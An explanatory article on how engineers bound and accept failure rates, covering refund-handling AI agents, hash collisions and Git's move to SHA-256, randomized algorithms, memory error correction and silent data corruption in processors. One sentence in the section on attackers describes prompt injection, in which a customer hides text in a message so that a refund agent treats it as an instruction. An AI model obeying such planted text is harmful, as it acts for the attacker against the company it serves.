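# Engineering controls for unreliable software components: how failure rates are bounded and when the remaining risk is accepted

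## What does it mean to bound a component's failure rate?

Bounding a component's failure rate means showing that the rate is below a stated figure under stated conditions. To build dependable systems from components that sometimes fail, engineers estimate how often each component fails, limit the damage when it does, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Designers of aircraft, memory chips and chemical plants have long worked this way, and companies that put AI agents in charge of real transactions now face the same task with a less familiar component.

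A backup service may identify files by a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file's contents. Two different files can have the same hash, which is called a collision. The service would then treat them as one file and might discard one of them. In a memory chip that stores a customer's balance, a cosmic ray can flip a bit, which makes the balance wrong but leaves the chip in working order. Such transient faults are many times more common in electronics than permanent ones, according to *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993). An AI agent that handles refund requests reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and then issues a refund, refuses one or passes the case to a person. It may occasionally refund the wrong order.

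### Failures, rates and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a component delivers departs from correct service. A fault causes an error, which is a damaged part of the system's state, and the error can lead to a failure. For the memory chip, the cosmic ray is the fault and the flipped bit is the error. The failure occurs only when a program reads out the wrong balance, which may never happen because another program may overwrite the bit first. Under this definition, a component can also fail while doing exactly what its specification requires, if the specification describes the job badly. For example, an agent can fail by faithfully applying a refund policy that has a gap in it.

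Engineers measure failure rates in failures per hour of operation or per demand, where a demand is one request to act. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes both as standard measures for industrial safety equipment. The per-demand rate suits a shutdown valve that sits idle until an emergency, and the hourly rate suits equipment that has to act often or continuously. For the refund agent, the natural unit is the request.

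Converting between a failure rate per hour and a probability of failure per demand requires the number of demands per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli give the example of a program whose probability of failure over a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If the program processes ten inputs per second, it handles 360,000 inputs during the mission, so the permitted failure rate per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

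People often abbreviate such figures by counting nines. "Three nines" means 99.9% success, or one failure per thousand demands. It can also describe availability, the share of time a service is up, in which case it allows almost nine hours of outage a year. Calculating a failure rate from a list of incidents requires the number of hours or demands over which they happened. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, find that reports of AI failures rarely include that number.

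Risk depends on how severe failures are as well as how often they happen. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*. An agent that wrongly refunds $20 once in a hundred requests loses an average of 20 cents per request, while one that wrongly refunds $20,000 once in ten thousand loses an average of $2, so the first may be a smaller risk even though it fails more often. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the controls have been applied. It is almost never zero, which is why Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Someone with the authority to do so has to decide what is acceptable.

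### Why a deterministic program fails with a probability

At first, failure rates may not seem to apply to software, because a program does not corrode as a valve does. A program run twice from the same state with the same input gives the same answer, so one could say that it is either right or wrong, without using probability.

Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA, agreed that a failure is certain once the input that triggers it arrives, but explained that failures still occur irregularly because nobody can predict the exact sequence of inputs a program will receive from its environment. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, points out that some faults are triggered by almost any input and others only by rare combinations. The program's failure probability is therefore the probability of meeting the circumstances that activate its faults.

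A component's failure rate depends on both its code and its operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. A change in the profile can change the failure rate even if the code stays the same.

Suppose that a component fails on any one demand with probability *p*. It survives one demand with probability 1 − *p* and survives *n* demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure in *n* demands is therefore

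1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent errs on one request in a hundred (*p* = 0.01), the chance of at least one error in a batch of a hundred (*n* = 100) is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a task needs a hundred correct steps, each with that failure rate, the agent completes it without error only about 37% of the time. To bring the 63% down to 1%, *p* has to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.0001. When *n* times *p* is far below one, that product is close to the chance of at least one error.

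The formula assumes that *p* stays the same from one demand to the next and that the demands succeed or fail independently. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software often breaks the first assumption. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs, using a counter that cannot go above 65,535. The program runs correctly 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor conclude that statistical models of software reliability tend to give overly optimistic predictions.

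Their examples seriously weaken the idea of a constant *p*, but they weaken the underlying argument less. Ladkin and Littlewood, whom they criticise, already accept that software fails in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur, and hold that the uncertainty is about when those circumstances will arrive. Butler and Finelli had also noted that a changing *p* would make the estimate even harder. A software failure rate seems meaningful as long as it comes with a stated operational profile. It deserves suspicion wherever a date, a counter or other hidden state can lead the program into conditions that nobody has observed.

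### What a language-model agent is, and why its output varies

A language-model agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software, with tools that can change data or the outside world. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses customer support as its running example. The software combines the customer's message, the refund policy, the account history and a list of available tools into one text. The model continues that text, and the software interprets the continuation as an action, such as a call to the order-lookup tool. The software then carries out the action, adds the result to the text and repeats the loop.

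The model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which each possible next action is a single token. Looking up the order has a probability of 63.7%, escalating the case 20.2%, asking for clarification 14.2% and denying the request 1.9%. Two runs on the same message can therefore select different actions at this step, and everything afterwards builds on the action selected.

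A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less probable tokens. In the toy case, halving the temperature cuts the chance of a denial from 1.9% to 0.1%, and doubling it instead raises the chance to 7.9%. At temperature zero, the software normally takes the most probable token every time.

Even that does not guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which the company sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size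 affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and hence the rounding, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. When the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical, though they took longer to generate.

Both birthplaces are correct, so the variation here was harmless. An agent can also be repeatable and wrong. If the most probable next step is a mistake, a model running repeatably at temperature zero will make that mistake every time it is given the same text.

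### Chance, shared causes and attackers

An engineer's options for dealing with a failure rate depend on whether the underlying faults occur at random or are part of the design, whether they affect components separately or together, and whether anyone is trying to cause them.

A random fault occurs by chance, so repeating the same operation will usually succeed. In the flipped bit example, the chip will hold the balance if it is written again. Safety standards also count corrosion and fatigue as random because nobody can predict when the part will fail, although a second attempt with a broken part will not succeed. A systematic fault is part of the design and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, so trying again does not help. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector in the wrong location, which may never detect smoke even though the device works. Lundteigen also warns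 that manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their published failure rates, even though these faults may well be the largest contributor once the equipment is in use.

The two sorts of fault also produce different patterns of failure. The 63% figure holds only if the hundred demands fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of all possible requests trigger a systematic fault, and that a malfunctioning website picks one request at random and sends it a hundred times. Then there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of a hundred. The average is one failure per hundred demands in both cases, but a company that could absorb one wrong refund a day might not survive a hundred at once. Agents can fail in either pattern, because their tokens are sampled randomly on each run, while the model's mistaken tendencies persist across runs.

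Two components that fail independently, each on one demand in a thousand, will fail together on one in a million. This calculation does not hold for common-cause failures, in which both components fail for the same reason. If two shutdown valves have the same undersized actuator, the device that moves the valve, both can fail to close in the same emergency, and the joint failure rate may be as high as one in a thousand. Butler and Finelli considered it reasonable to assume independence for physical faults in computers with separate housings, separate power supplies and electrical isolation. They rejected the assumption for design faults, which come from human reasoning, because no physical law prevents two programmers from making the same mistake. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, which weakens any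 scheme that relies on several copies voting.

A failure rate measured on honest customers does not bound the rate under attack, because an attacker replaces the operational profile with one of their own. On a system that receives a million random inputs a day, a fault that one input in a trillion triggers would surface about once in 2,700 years. Someone who knows the triggering input can send it immediately. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses protocols that a hostile opponent can interfere with, and compares the task to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The refund agent is exposed to such attacks through prompt injection, in which a customer hides text in a message or an attachment so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

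### Where a bound comes from

An engineer can derive a bound from a mathematical model, measure it, or reduce the failure rate through the surrounding system.

Engineers can derive a bound on the hash's failure rate from a model of its behavior. If hash values behave like random draws, the probability of a collision can be calculated from the length of the hash and the number of files. Even if the calculation is correct, the bound can still be wrong if the real component does not behave as the model assumes.

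Measurement works well for the chip and the agent because engineers can count their failures over a known number of hours or demands, in tests or in service. The results are misleading when test conditions differ from real use. Measurement is also impractical for very rare failures, and Rushby puts the feasible limit for software at about 10⁻⁴.

Reduction means adding safeguards around a component on the assumption that it will fail. Extra bits in memory make it possible to detect and correct a flipped bit. An action gate, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks each proposed action, can block any refund above $50. These safeguards protect less than expected when they share a cause of failure with the component they guard, or when a case arises that their designer did not foresee.

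The methods work best together. A company might measure how often its agent issues wrong refunds and also cap each refund at $50. If the true error rate is ten times the measured rate, the company still loses at most $50 on each wrong refund.

Every bound also holds for only a limited time. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence may no longer apply when the system changes. A shutdown valve may stay the same for years, but they say that for an agent, a new prompt, a new model version or an additional tool is enough to require fresh tests of whatever the change affects.

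## Why do engineers treat an accidental hash collision as negligible?

Engineers treat an accidental hash collision as negligible because they can calculate its probability, which for a long enough hash is far below that of any other failure in the system. The calculation assumes that hashes behave like random draws. Nobody can prove this for the functions in everyday use, so most of the disagreement is about how far to trust the assumption.

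A hash function always gives the same hash for the same data. There are only 2ᵇ possible hashes of *b* bits but no limit on the number of possible files, so some files must have the same hash. SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, produces 160-bit hashes, and the newer SHA-256 produces 256-bit hashes.

If two files have different hashes, the files certainly differ. If the hashes match, many programs conclude that the files are the same without checking their contents, a practice that *An Analysis of Compare-by-hash* (Henson, 2003) calls compare-by-hash. A sender can first transmit the 20-byte hash of a 4,096-byte block. If the receiver already has a block with that hash, the sender skips the block itself, which saves about 99.5% of the bandwidth. The file-synchronising tool rsync works this way. Git, which most programmers use to record changes to their code, names every file and revision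 by its hash.

### The birthday bound

Suppose that a store holds *n* different files and that their hashes behave like independent random draws. Any given pair of files then has a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of sharing a hash. The *n* files form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about *n*²/2 when *n* is large. Adding up the chances for all the pairs gives the approximate probability of at least one collision:

*p* ≈ *n*²/2 × 1/2ᵇ = *n*²/2ᵇ⁺¹

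The same reasoning explains why two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, since 23 people form 253 pairs. Mathematicians therefore call the result the birthday bound. The sum overstates the probability because it counts a store with two collisions twice. The limits in *Compare-by-Hash* (Black, 2006) put the true probability between about 63% and 100% of the sum, as long as the sum is no greater than one.

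If a backup service stores 2⁴⁰ objects (about 1.1 trillion) and uses a 160-bit hash, the probability of any accidental collision in the whole store is (2⁴⁰)² / 2¹⁶¹ = 2⁻⁸¹, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. This probability does not depend on how long the service keeps those objects.

The formula also applies to random UUIDs, identifiers that let separate machines label records without coordinating. A random UUID has 128 bits, of which 122 are random. For 10¹² of them, the probability of a duplicate is 10²⁴/2¹²³, or about 10⁻¹³.

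| Identifier | Items | Chance that one given pair matches | Chance that any pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit hash | 2⁴⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | practically certain |
| Random UUID (122 random bits) | 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 128-bit hash | 2⁴⁰ | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 160-bit hash | 2⁴⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 256-bit hash | 2⁴⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁴ |

The collision probability for a single pair of objects can be misleading. With a 64-bit hash, a given pair almost never matches, yet a store of 2⁴⁰ objects would contain about 33,000 colliding pairs. Doubling the number of objects quadruples the probability of a collision, so a designer needs two more bits to keep that probability the same.

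Both sides of the dispute over compare-by-hash mixed up the two probabilities. Henson gave the chance of a collision among *n* blocks as 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ, which is the chance that at least one of *n* separate pairs matches. Welinder (2005) pointed out in *Val Henson's critique of hash-based content storage systems*, a Git mailing list discussion, that a collision should be certain once there are 2ᵇ blocks. Henson's formula gives only 63% at that point. For the backup service it gives 2⁻¹²⁰, which is too low by a factor of about 550 billion, so the mistake understated the risk Henson was warning about.

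Black corrected the formula in an appendix, but the paper's conclusion gives the chance of an accidental collision as about 2⁻¹⁶⁰, which is the chance for a single pair. That figure suits rsync better than a backup store because rsync, as Black describes it, compares only files with the same name, so the number of comparisons grows with *n* rather than *n*².

None of these corrections makes an accidental collision likely. According to Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, a single project using a 160-bit hash would need about 1.4 × 10²⁴ files to reach a 50% chance of one.

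### The dispute over compare-by-hash

Supporters of compare-by-hash often argued that hardware errors are far more common than collisions, so the added risk hardly matters. Henson accepted that the calculated collision rate looks tiny compared with the rate of undetected network errors, but denied that the two are comparable.

Henson argued that a collision is silent. If two inputs had the same SHA-1 hash, a system that compares by hash would read or overwrite the wrong data without reporting an error, and the damage might not be noticed until the last good backup was gone. A collision is also repeatable and depends on the data. Most hardware errors are transient and affect whatever data is there at the time, so a second disk or server usually holds a good copy. Two colliding files go wrong every time, on every server that uses the same hash, which makes a collision both a systematic fault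 and a common-cause failure. It is also hard to repair, because the bug is the hash function itself.

Henson's best-known example is VAL-1, an invented hash function that gives the same output as SHA-1 for every input except 0, for which it gives the hash of 1. On random inputs, VAL-1 produces collisions almost exactly as often as SHA-1 does, but it would be useless in a file system because real data is full of zeros and ones. Henson used the example to argue that the probability of a collision on random inputs is not enough to judge a hash function.

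Black answered that nobody chooses a hash function by its average behaviour on random inputs. Cryptographers require collision resistance, which means that it must be computationally impractical to find any two inputs with the same hash. VAL-1 fails this requirement because its colliding pair is public.

VAL-1 shows that an average over random inputs does not bound the failure rate on the inputs a system actually receives, just as a failure rate measured under one operational profile may not hold under another. Collision resistance provides evidence about those actual inputs. If skilled people have searched for a colliding pair for years and found none, ordinary files are very unlikely to contain one by chance. But this evidence comes from failed searches, so a successful search can overturn it.

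Henson argued less convincingly that the calculation requires random inputs, and called the fact that real data is not random the key to the weakness of compare-by-hash. Black replied that designers build cryptographic hash functions to imitate a random function, which can be pictured as an endless table with an independent random number beside every possible input. With such a table, even two files that differ by one letter get unrelated hashes. Black conceded that no fixed program can be a random function, but most researchers thought SHA-1 imitated one well. The birthday bound therefore doesn't require random inputs, only different inputs and a hash function that imitates a random function well.

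Henson's other example is a hypothetical program called SHA1@home that searches for SHA-1 collisions and keeps its results in a file system that compares blocks by their SHA-1 hashes. When the program finds a colliding pair and reads both blocks back to check them, the file system returns the same block twice, so the program misses the collision. Black thought the example contrived, and noted that an efficient search would store only occasional "landmark" hashes, such as those with 40 leading zeros, and would need far fewer than 2⁸⁰ blocks. However, a similar failure occurred in February 2017, when developers of the browser engine WebKit added two newly published colliding files to their code repository as test data. This unintentionally stopped the repository from working properly, because its software, Subversion, used SHA-1 to avoid storing duplicates.

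Black said little about collisions being silent and repeatable, which matters for deciding what to accept because it makes a collision more severe than a passing hardware error. But severity alone is not enough to support Henson's conclusion. If a collision in the backup service destroyed data worth a trillion dollars, a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁵ would make the expected loss less than a trillionth of a dollar.

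The chance that the model is wrong deserves more attention. Suppose an engineer estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the hash function has an undiscovered flaw that ordinary files would trigger. That is more than 10¹⁸ times the calculated probability of a collision, so almost all the remaining risk lies outside the calculation. According to Henson's list, such a flaw would corrupt data silently, affect every copy and persist until someone replaced the hash function.

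Experience is some reassurance about such flaws, but it cannot confirm the calculated figure. Chacon knows of no accidental collision in the history of Git, across billions of files and revisions. If programs had compared ten billion objects with one another and found no match among the 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, that would suggest that a pair collides less than about once in 10¹⁹. The model gives about once in 10⁴⁸. To accept that much lower figure, engineers have to rely on the mathematics and on the cryptographers' failed searches.

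Henson also asked whether it is enough for software to be no worse than hardware, and whether anyone would accept a file system that lost files slightly less often than users deleted them by accident. This is a fair objection to any argument that excuses one failure by pointing to a more common one. It is weaker against a probability of 2⁻⁸¹, which adds practically nothing to the total risk.

H. Peter Anvin (2005), a Linux developer in the same mailing-list discussion as Welinder, dismissed Henson's paper as amounting to "this makes me feel nervous". He granted one criticism, that engineers may not know enough about how long a cryptographic hash function will remain sound, and this turned out to be the one that mattered for Git.

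### What happened to SHA-1

Black complained that Henson never said whether the concern was accidental collisions or an intelligent attacker. Black considered even MD4 adequate against accidental collisions, though it was an older function for which people could already find collisions by hand. For deliberate attacks, Black estimated that a general search for a SHA-1 collision would cost about $80 million and take two years, and suggested SHA-256 for anyone worried about attackers with that much money. Black also expected a collision found by trying random blocks to be of little use, because the blocks would probably be meaningless.

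That last argument was already doubtful in 2006. Black's own paper lists attacks on the older function MD5 that researchers had used to make pairs of certificates, documents and Linux programs with matching hashes. It also mentions a claimed attack on SHA-1 that would need about 2⁶³ operations, far fewer than the roughly 2⁸⁰ needed for a general search.

In February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published SHAttered, the first public SHA-1 collision. They produced two valid PDF files that displayed different content but had the same hash. According to Git's *Upcoming breaking changes* document, the attack took 2⁶³ operations, about 131,000 times fewer than 2⁸⁰. The computation used roughly 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor time.

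The two PDFs had to begin with the same data. In 2020 another team published Shambles, a chosen-prefix collision that removed this restriction. The attacker chooses two different beginnings, such as the details of two different people, and computes endings that make the hashes match. According to Git's document, this attack also takes 2⁶³ operations. Chacon estimates that a deliberate collision now costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, over a thousand times less than Black's figure.

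An attacker could use a collision against Git by preparing two files with the same hash, one harmless and one malicious. Reviewers accept the harmless file, and a maintainer signs the revision that contains it. The attacker then distributes the malicious file, and the signature still appears valid because it covers only the hash. The attacker has to create both files in advance, because matching a file that someone else has already written requires a second-preimage attack, which is much harder.

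The attacks depend on carefully computed blocks of data that ordinary files have practically no chance of containing, so they did not change the probability of an accidental collision. The backup service can still use the figure of 2⁻⁸¹ for files that nobody has designed to collide, but no longer for files from strangers.

Git's developers first responded with a hardened version of SHA-1, which became the default in version 2.13.0 in 2017. This version checks each input for traces of known attack methods, and Git rejects data that contains them. Git's transition plan says this protects against SHAttered but warns that future attacks may have no workable countermeasure. In late 2018 the project chose SHA-256 as SHA-1's replacement.

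The replacement has been slow because Git also uses its hashes to name revisions. Every revision contains the hash of the one before it, so changing the hash function changes every name in a project's history, and thousands of people may hold copies of that history. Under the plan, each repository can switch separately and keep a table that translates between old and new names. Corbet (2025), in *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*, reports that Git has supported SHA-256 repositories since version 2.29 in 2020. However, repositories with different hash functions also need to exchange revisions. Corbet quotes an estimate by brian m. carlson, who has done almost all of this work, that making this possible would take 200 to 400 sets of code changes, of which about 100 were finished by October 2025.

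Git 3.0 will make SHA-256 the default for new repositories. In the mailing-list thread *When should we release Git 3.0?*, carlson (2025) explained that existing repositories will keep their hash function and that cloning a repository will preserve it. The project has no plan to deprecate the SHA-1 format. In the same thread, Michal (2025), a Git user, reported that GitHub rejected SHA-256 repositories while Gitea accepted them.

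Git 3.0 had not been released by the beginning of December 2026. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reports that version 2.98 is the third-to-last release before 3.0, according to the release notes for a 2.98 preview. The same week's news included a faster version of SHA-1 with collision detection for Git for Windows, so developers are still improving the old function as they prepare to replace it.

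Because 160 bits are plenty to guard against accidental collisions, Chacon would be right, if accidents were the only concern, to argue that the new default will take up a great deal of everyone's time for almost no practical benefit. The reason to switch is deliberate attacks, particularly those that the hardened function cannot detect. Git's developers chose a successor eight years ago and have not yet made it the default, which supports Henson's warning that a broken hash function is hard to fix. Waiting for a worse attack before starting would have left users exposed for years. That was a good reason to begin early, but it does not show that hosting services and other tools are ready for a new default.

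### Who supplies the randomness?

SHA-1 makes no random choices, so engineers estimate its collision probability by treating it as if it were a randomly chosen function. When an algorithm does draw random numbers as it runs, its designers can sometimes prove an error bound that holds for every input, including one chosen by an attacker.

The Miller–Rabin primality test, which cryptographic software uses to find large primes, is the standard example. To test an odd number *N*, the program writes *N* − 1 as 2ˢ × *d*, where *d* is odd, and picks a random base *a* between 1 and *N* − 1. It raises *a* to the power *d* and takes the remainder after dividing by *N*. If the remainder is 1 or *N* − 1, the number passes. Otherwise the program squares the remainder up to *s* − 1 times, taking the remainder after dividing by *N* each time, and the number passes if *N* − 1 appears. Every prime passes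 with every base, so a number that fails is certainly composite.

For example, take *N* = 221, which is 13 × 17. Here *N* − 1 is 220, or 2² × 55. With base 137, the first remainder is 188 and the squaring step gives 205, so 221 fails the test, which proves that it is composite. With base 174, the remainders are 47 and then 220, so 221 passes by mistake. Only 6 of the 220 possible bases produce this error.

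Mathematicians have proved that at most a quarter of the bases can mislead the test, whatever odd composite number it receives. If the program draws a fresh base for each of *k* rounds, a composite number passes them all with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. Forty rounds bring this down to 2⁻⁸⁰, about the same as the chance of a collision in the backup service. (The bound is the chance that a given composite passes. The chance that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested.)

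The proof holds wherever *N* came from, but it requires bases that an attacker cannot predict. If a program always uses the same short list of bases, it repeats the same errors, and mathematicians have constructed composite numbers that pass the test with such lists. Repeating the test helps only because each round makes a new random choice, whereas hashing two colliding files again gives the same collision.

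No comparable theorem guarantees that at most a quarter of a language-model agent's randomly sampled answers to any given request will be wrong. A single failed round of Miller–Rabin also proves that the number is composite, however many other rounds it passes, whereas one dissenting answer from an agent does not by itself prove which answer is right.

A hash table, for example, relies on randomness in its inputs and can become very slow without it. It stores items in numbered slots and uses a short hash of each item's name to choose the slot. Collisions are routine, and the program handles them correctly by comparing the full names within a slot, so they only slow it down. If the items spread out evenly, the number of steps needed to add them all is roughly proportional to the number of items. If 100,000 items all land in one slot, the program compares each new name with all the earlier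 ones, which takes about five billion comparisons.

Ordinary data rarely puts many keys in the same slot of a hash table, even when the hash function is very simple. *Why Simple Hash Functions Work Well, Part II* (2007) suggests that randomness in the data and in the choice of function together give results as good as those of a truly random function. An attacker can remove the randomness in the data. In 2003 security researchers described how to flood a table with names chosen to share a slot, and in 2011 others showed that a modest web request could tie up servers written in PHP, Java, Python and several other languages. Those servers used fixed, public hash functions, so anyone could work out the colliding names in advance.

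Language developers responded with keyed hashing. When the program starts, it draws a secret random key and mixes it into every hash, so an attacker has to choose names without knowing which ones will collide. With a suitable function, any two names share a slot for only a small fraction of the possible keys, so the bound covers hostile names as well as ordinary ones. But researchers found that some early keyed functions let attackers construct names that collided under every key. Several languages then adopted SipHash, a keyed function designed to withstand such attacks.

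Henson considered a similar remedy for compare-by-hash, which was to add a new random seed to each comparison. The system would then have to rehash every candidate block each time, which would cancel most of the savings. A private backup service can avoid this rehashing by keeping one secret key for its whole store. Git cannot, because people who have never met need to calculate the same name for the same file.

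## How are hardware errors counted, corrected and missed?

Hardware engineers count errors per billion hours of operation, and they correct most memory errors by storing a few extra bits with the data. They miss many errors in a processor's calculations, because the usual protections assume a chip works properly unless something disturbs it.

### Failures per billion hours

The usual unit for hardware failure rates is FIT, which stands for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours, such as 100,000 devices running for 10,000 hours each (about 14 months). The number of failures to expect in a fleet is therefore

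devices × hours × FIT / 10⁹

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that radiation causes 50,000 FIT (failures per billion device-hours) in unprotected SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. A device with that rate would fail about once every 2.3 years, and a fleet of 100,000 would have five failures every hour. An error-correcting code cuts the rate about a thousandfold, to 50 FIT, which leaves the same fleet with about 44 failures a year. IBM's target for silent errors in its Power4 systems was 114 FIT, or about 100 a year in a fleet of that size.

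A bit flip caused by radiation, like the cosmic-ray flip in the customer's balance, is a soft error. Particles arrive at random, so engineers usually model soft errors as rare and independent. Under that model, the same small block of memory is extremely unlikely to have a second flip soon after the first.

Like any average, a FIT figure does not show whether the failures are spread across many chips or concentrated in one.

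### How a code repairs one flipped bit

One extra bit, called a parity bit, is enough to detect a single flipped bit. The memory sets the parity bit so that the total number of 1s is even. An odd total later shows that at least one bit has changed, but not which one. In 1950 Richard Hamming published codes that use several overlapping parity checks to locate the error.

Suppose that the memory has to store the four data bits 1011. It puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word and fills positions 1, 2 and 4 with check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even within its own group:

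- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The checks are numbered 1, 2 and 4, and each position from 1 to 7 belongs to the checks that add up to its number. Position 6, for example, belongs only to checks 4 and 2. Each of these seven positions therefore has its own combination of checks. Position 8 holds a parity bit for the whole word.

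| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | check | check | data | check | data | data | data | overall parity |
| Stored word | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| Two flips | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| Three flips | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | **1** | **0** | 1 | 0 |

If bit 6 flips, the overall parity becomes odd, and checks 2 and 4 fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 6, so the circuit flips bit 6 back.

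If bits 3 and 6 both flip, the overall parity stays even but checks 1 and 4 fail, which a single flip cannot cause. The failed checks add up to 5, the position of a correct bit, so flipping that bit would add a third error. The circuit instead reports an uncorrectable error, and the software can stop or fetch another copy of the data.

If bits 3, 5 and 6 flip, all three group checks pass and only the overall parity is wrong. The circuit treats this as a harmless flip of bit 8, inverts that bit and delivers 0101 as good data. The code works because one flip is normally far more likely than three. Computer memory commonly uses a larger version of this code, with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that such codes are unreliable against three or more flips and give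 no protection against errors that occur during computation.

### Scrubbing and checksums

The longer a flipped bit stays in memory, the more likely it is that another bit in the same word will flip too. Many memory controllers therefore scrub the memory by regularly reading every word, correcting any single flip and writing the word back. If a word suffers λ flips per hour on average and the controller scrubs it every *T* hours, the chance of two flips in one interval is about (λ*T*)²/2. There are 1/*T* intervals per hour, so double errors occur about λ²*T*/2 times per hour, and scrubbing ten times as often makes them ten times rarer. This calculation assumes that flips are independent. More frequent scrubbing will not help if a broken connection damages several bits of a word at once.

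Data can also be damaged on a disk, in a cable or in a controller. An end-to-end checksum can detect this damage. The program that creates a record calculates a short check value from it, and the program that uses the record calculates the value again. If the two values differ, the data was damaged somewhere in between, and repairing it requires a second copy. The checksum cannot detect earlier mistakes. If a processor adds up a customer's balance wrongly and then calculates the checksum, the checksum will match the wrong balance.

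### Chips that compute wrongly without any signal

In 2021 engineers at Google and Facebook reported processors that gave wrong results and kept running, although most software assumes that a processor either calculates correctly or stops. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) described Google processor cores (the parts of a chip that execute instructions) whose small manufacturing defects occasionally caused wrong results. They found a few of these "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. According to the paper's abstract, a small change to a program could greatly change its reliability, because the errors may come from one specific component of the processor.

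At Facebook, Dixit and colleagues traced one such defect after files went missing from a database. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it and skipped any file of size zero. One machine sometimes calculated zero for files that had contents, so the software never wrote them to the database. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual. The engineers eventually found that core 59 always gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². Tests on hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data, a rate orders of magnitude higher than soft-error models had predicted.

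Such a defect is partly like a random fault and partly like a systematic one. It arises by chance in a particular chip, so the same calculation will usually succeed on another. But on core 59 the error recurred whenever the triggering numbers did, so retrying the calculation there was useless. Error-correcting memory could not help either, because the answer was already wrong before it was stored.

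Google published much more extensive figures in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound because their own tests cannot find every bad chip.

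Mitra and colleagues also ran many tests on processors they already knew were defective, drawn from two platforms. The median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of testing, or about one every 1,200 hours. Tests might trigger a defect more often than ordinary work does, but checks on real training jobs found a similar median rate of 916,000 for defective AI accelerators.

By these estimates, a fleet of 100,000 chips would contain about 100 bad ones. If each produced errors at the median rate for processors, together they would produce about 720 wrong outputs in a year of continuous use. The fleet would average 820 FIT, about seven times IBM's old target. The real total could be much higher, because a median does not reflect how bad the worst chips are. The errors would all come from one chip in a thousand, so an engineer who finds a wrong output should suspect the chip responsible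 of producing more.

Bad chips are hard to find because factories can rarely test each one for more than a few minutes. On one widely used server platform, Google found only 12% of its defective machines in tests before deployment. Later tests on idle or offline machines found another 29%. Forensic analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found another 49%, and checks built into important software services found the last 10%. Each percentage counts only machines that the earlier methods had missed, so the figures can't be used to rank how well the methods would work alone.

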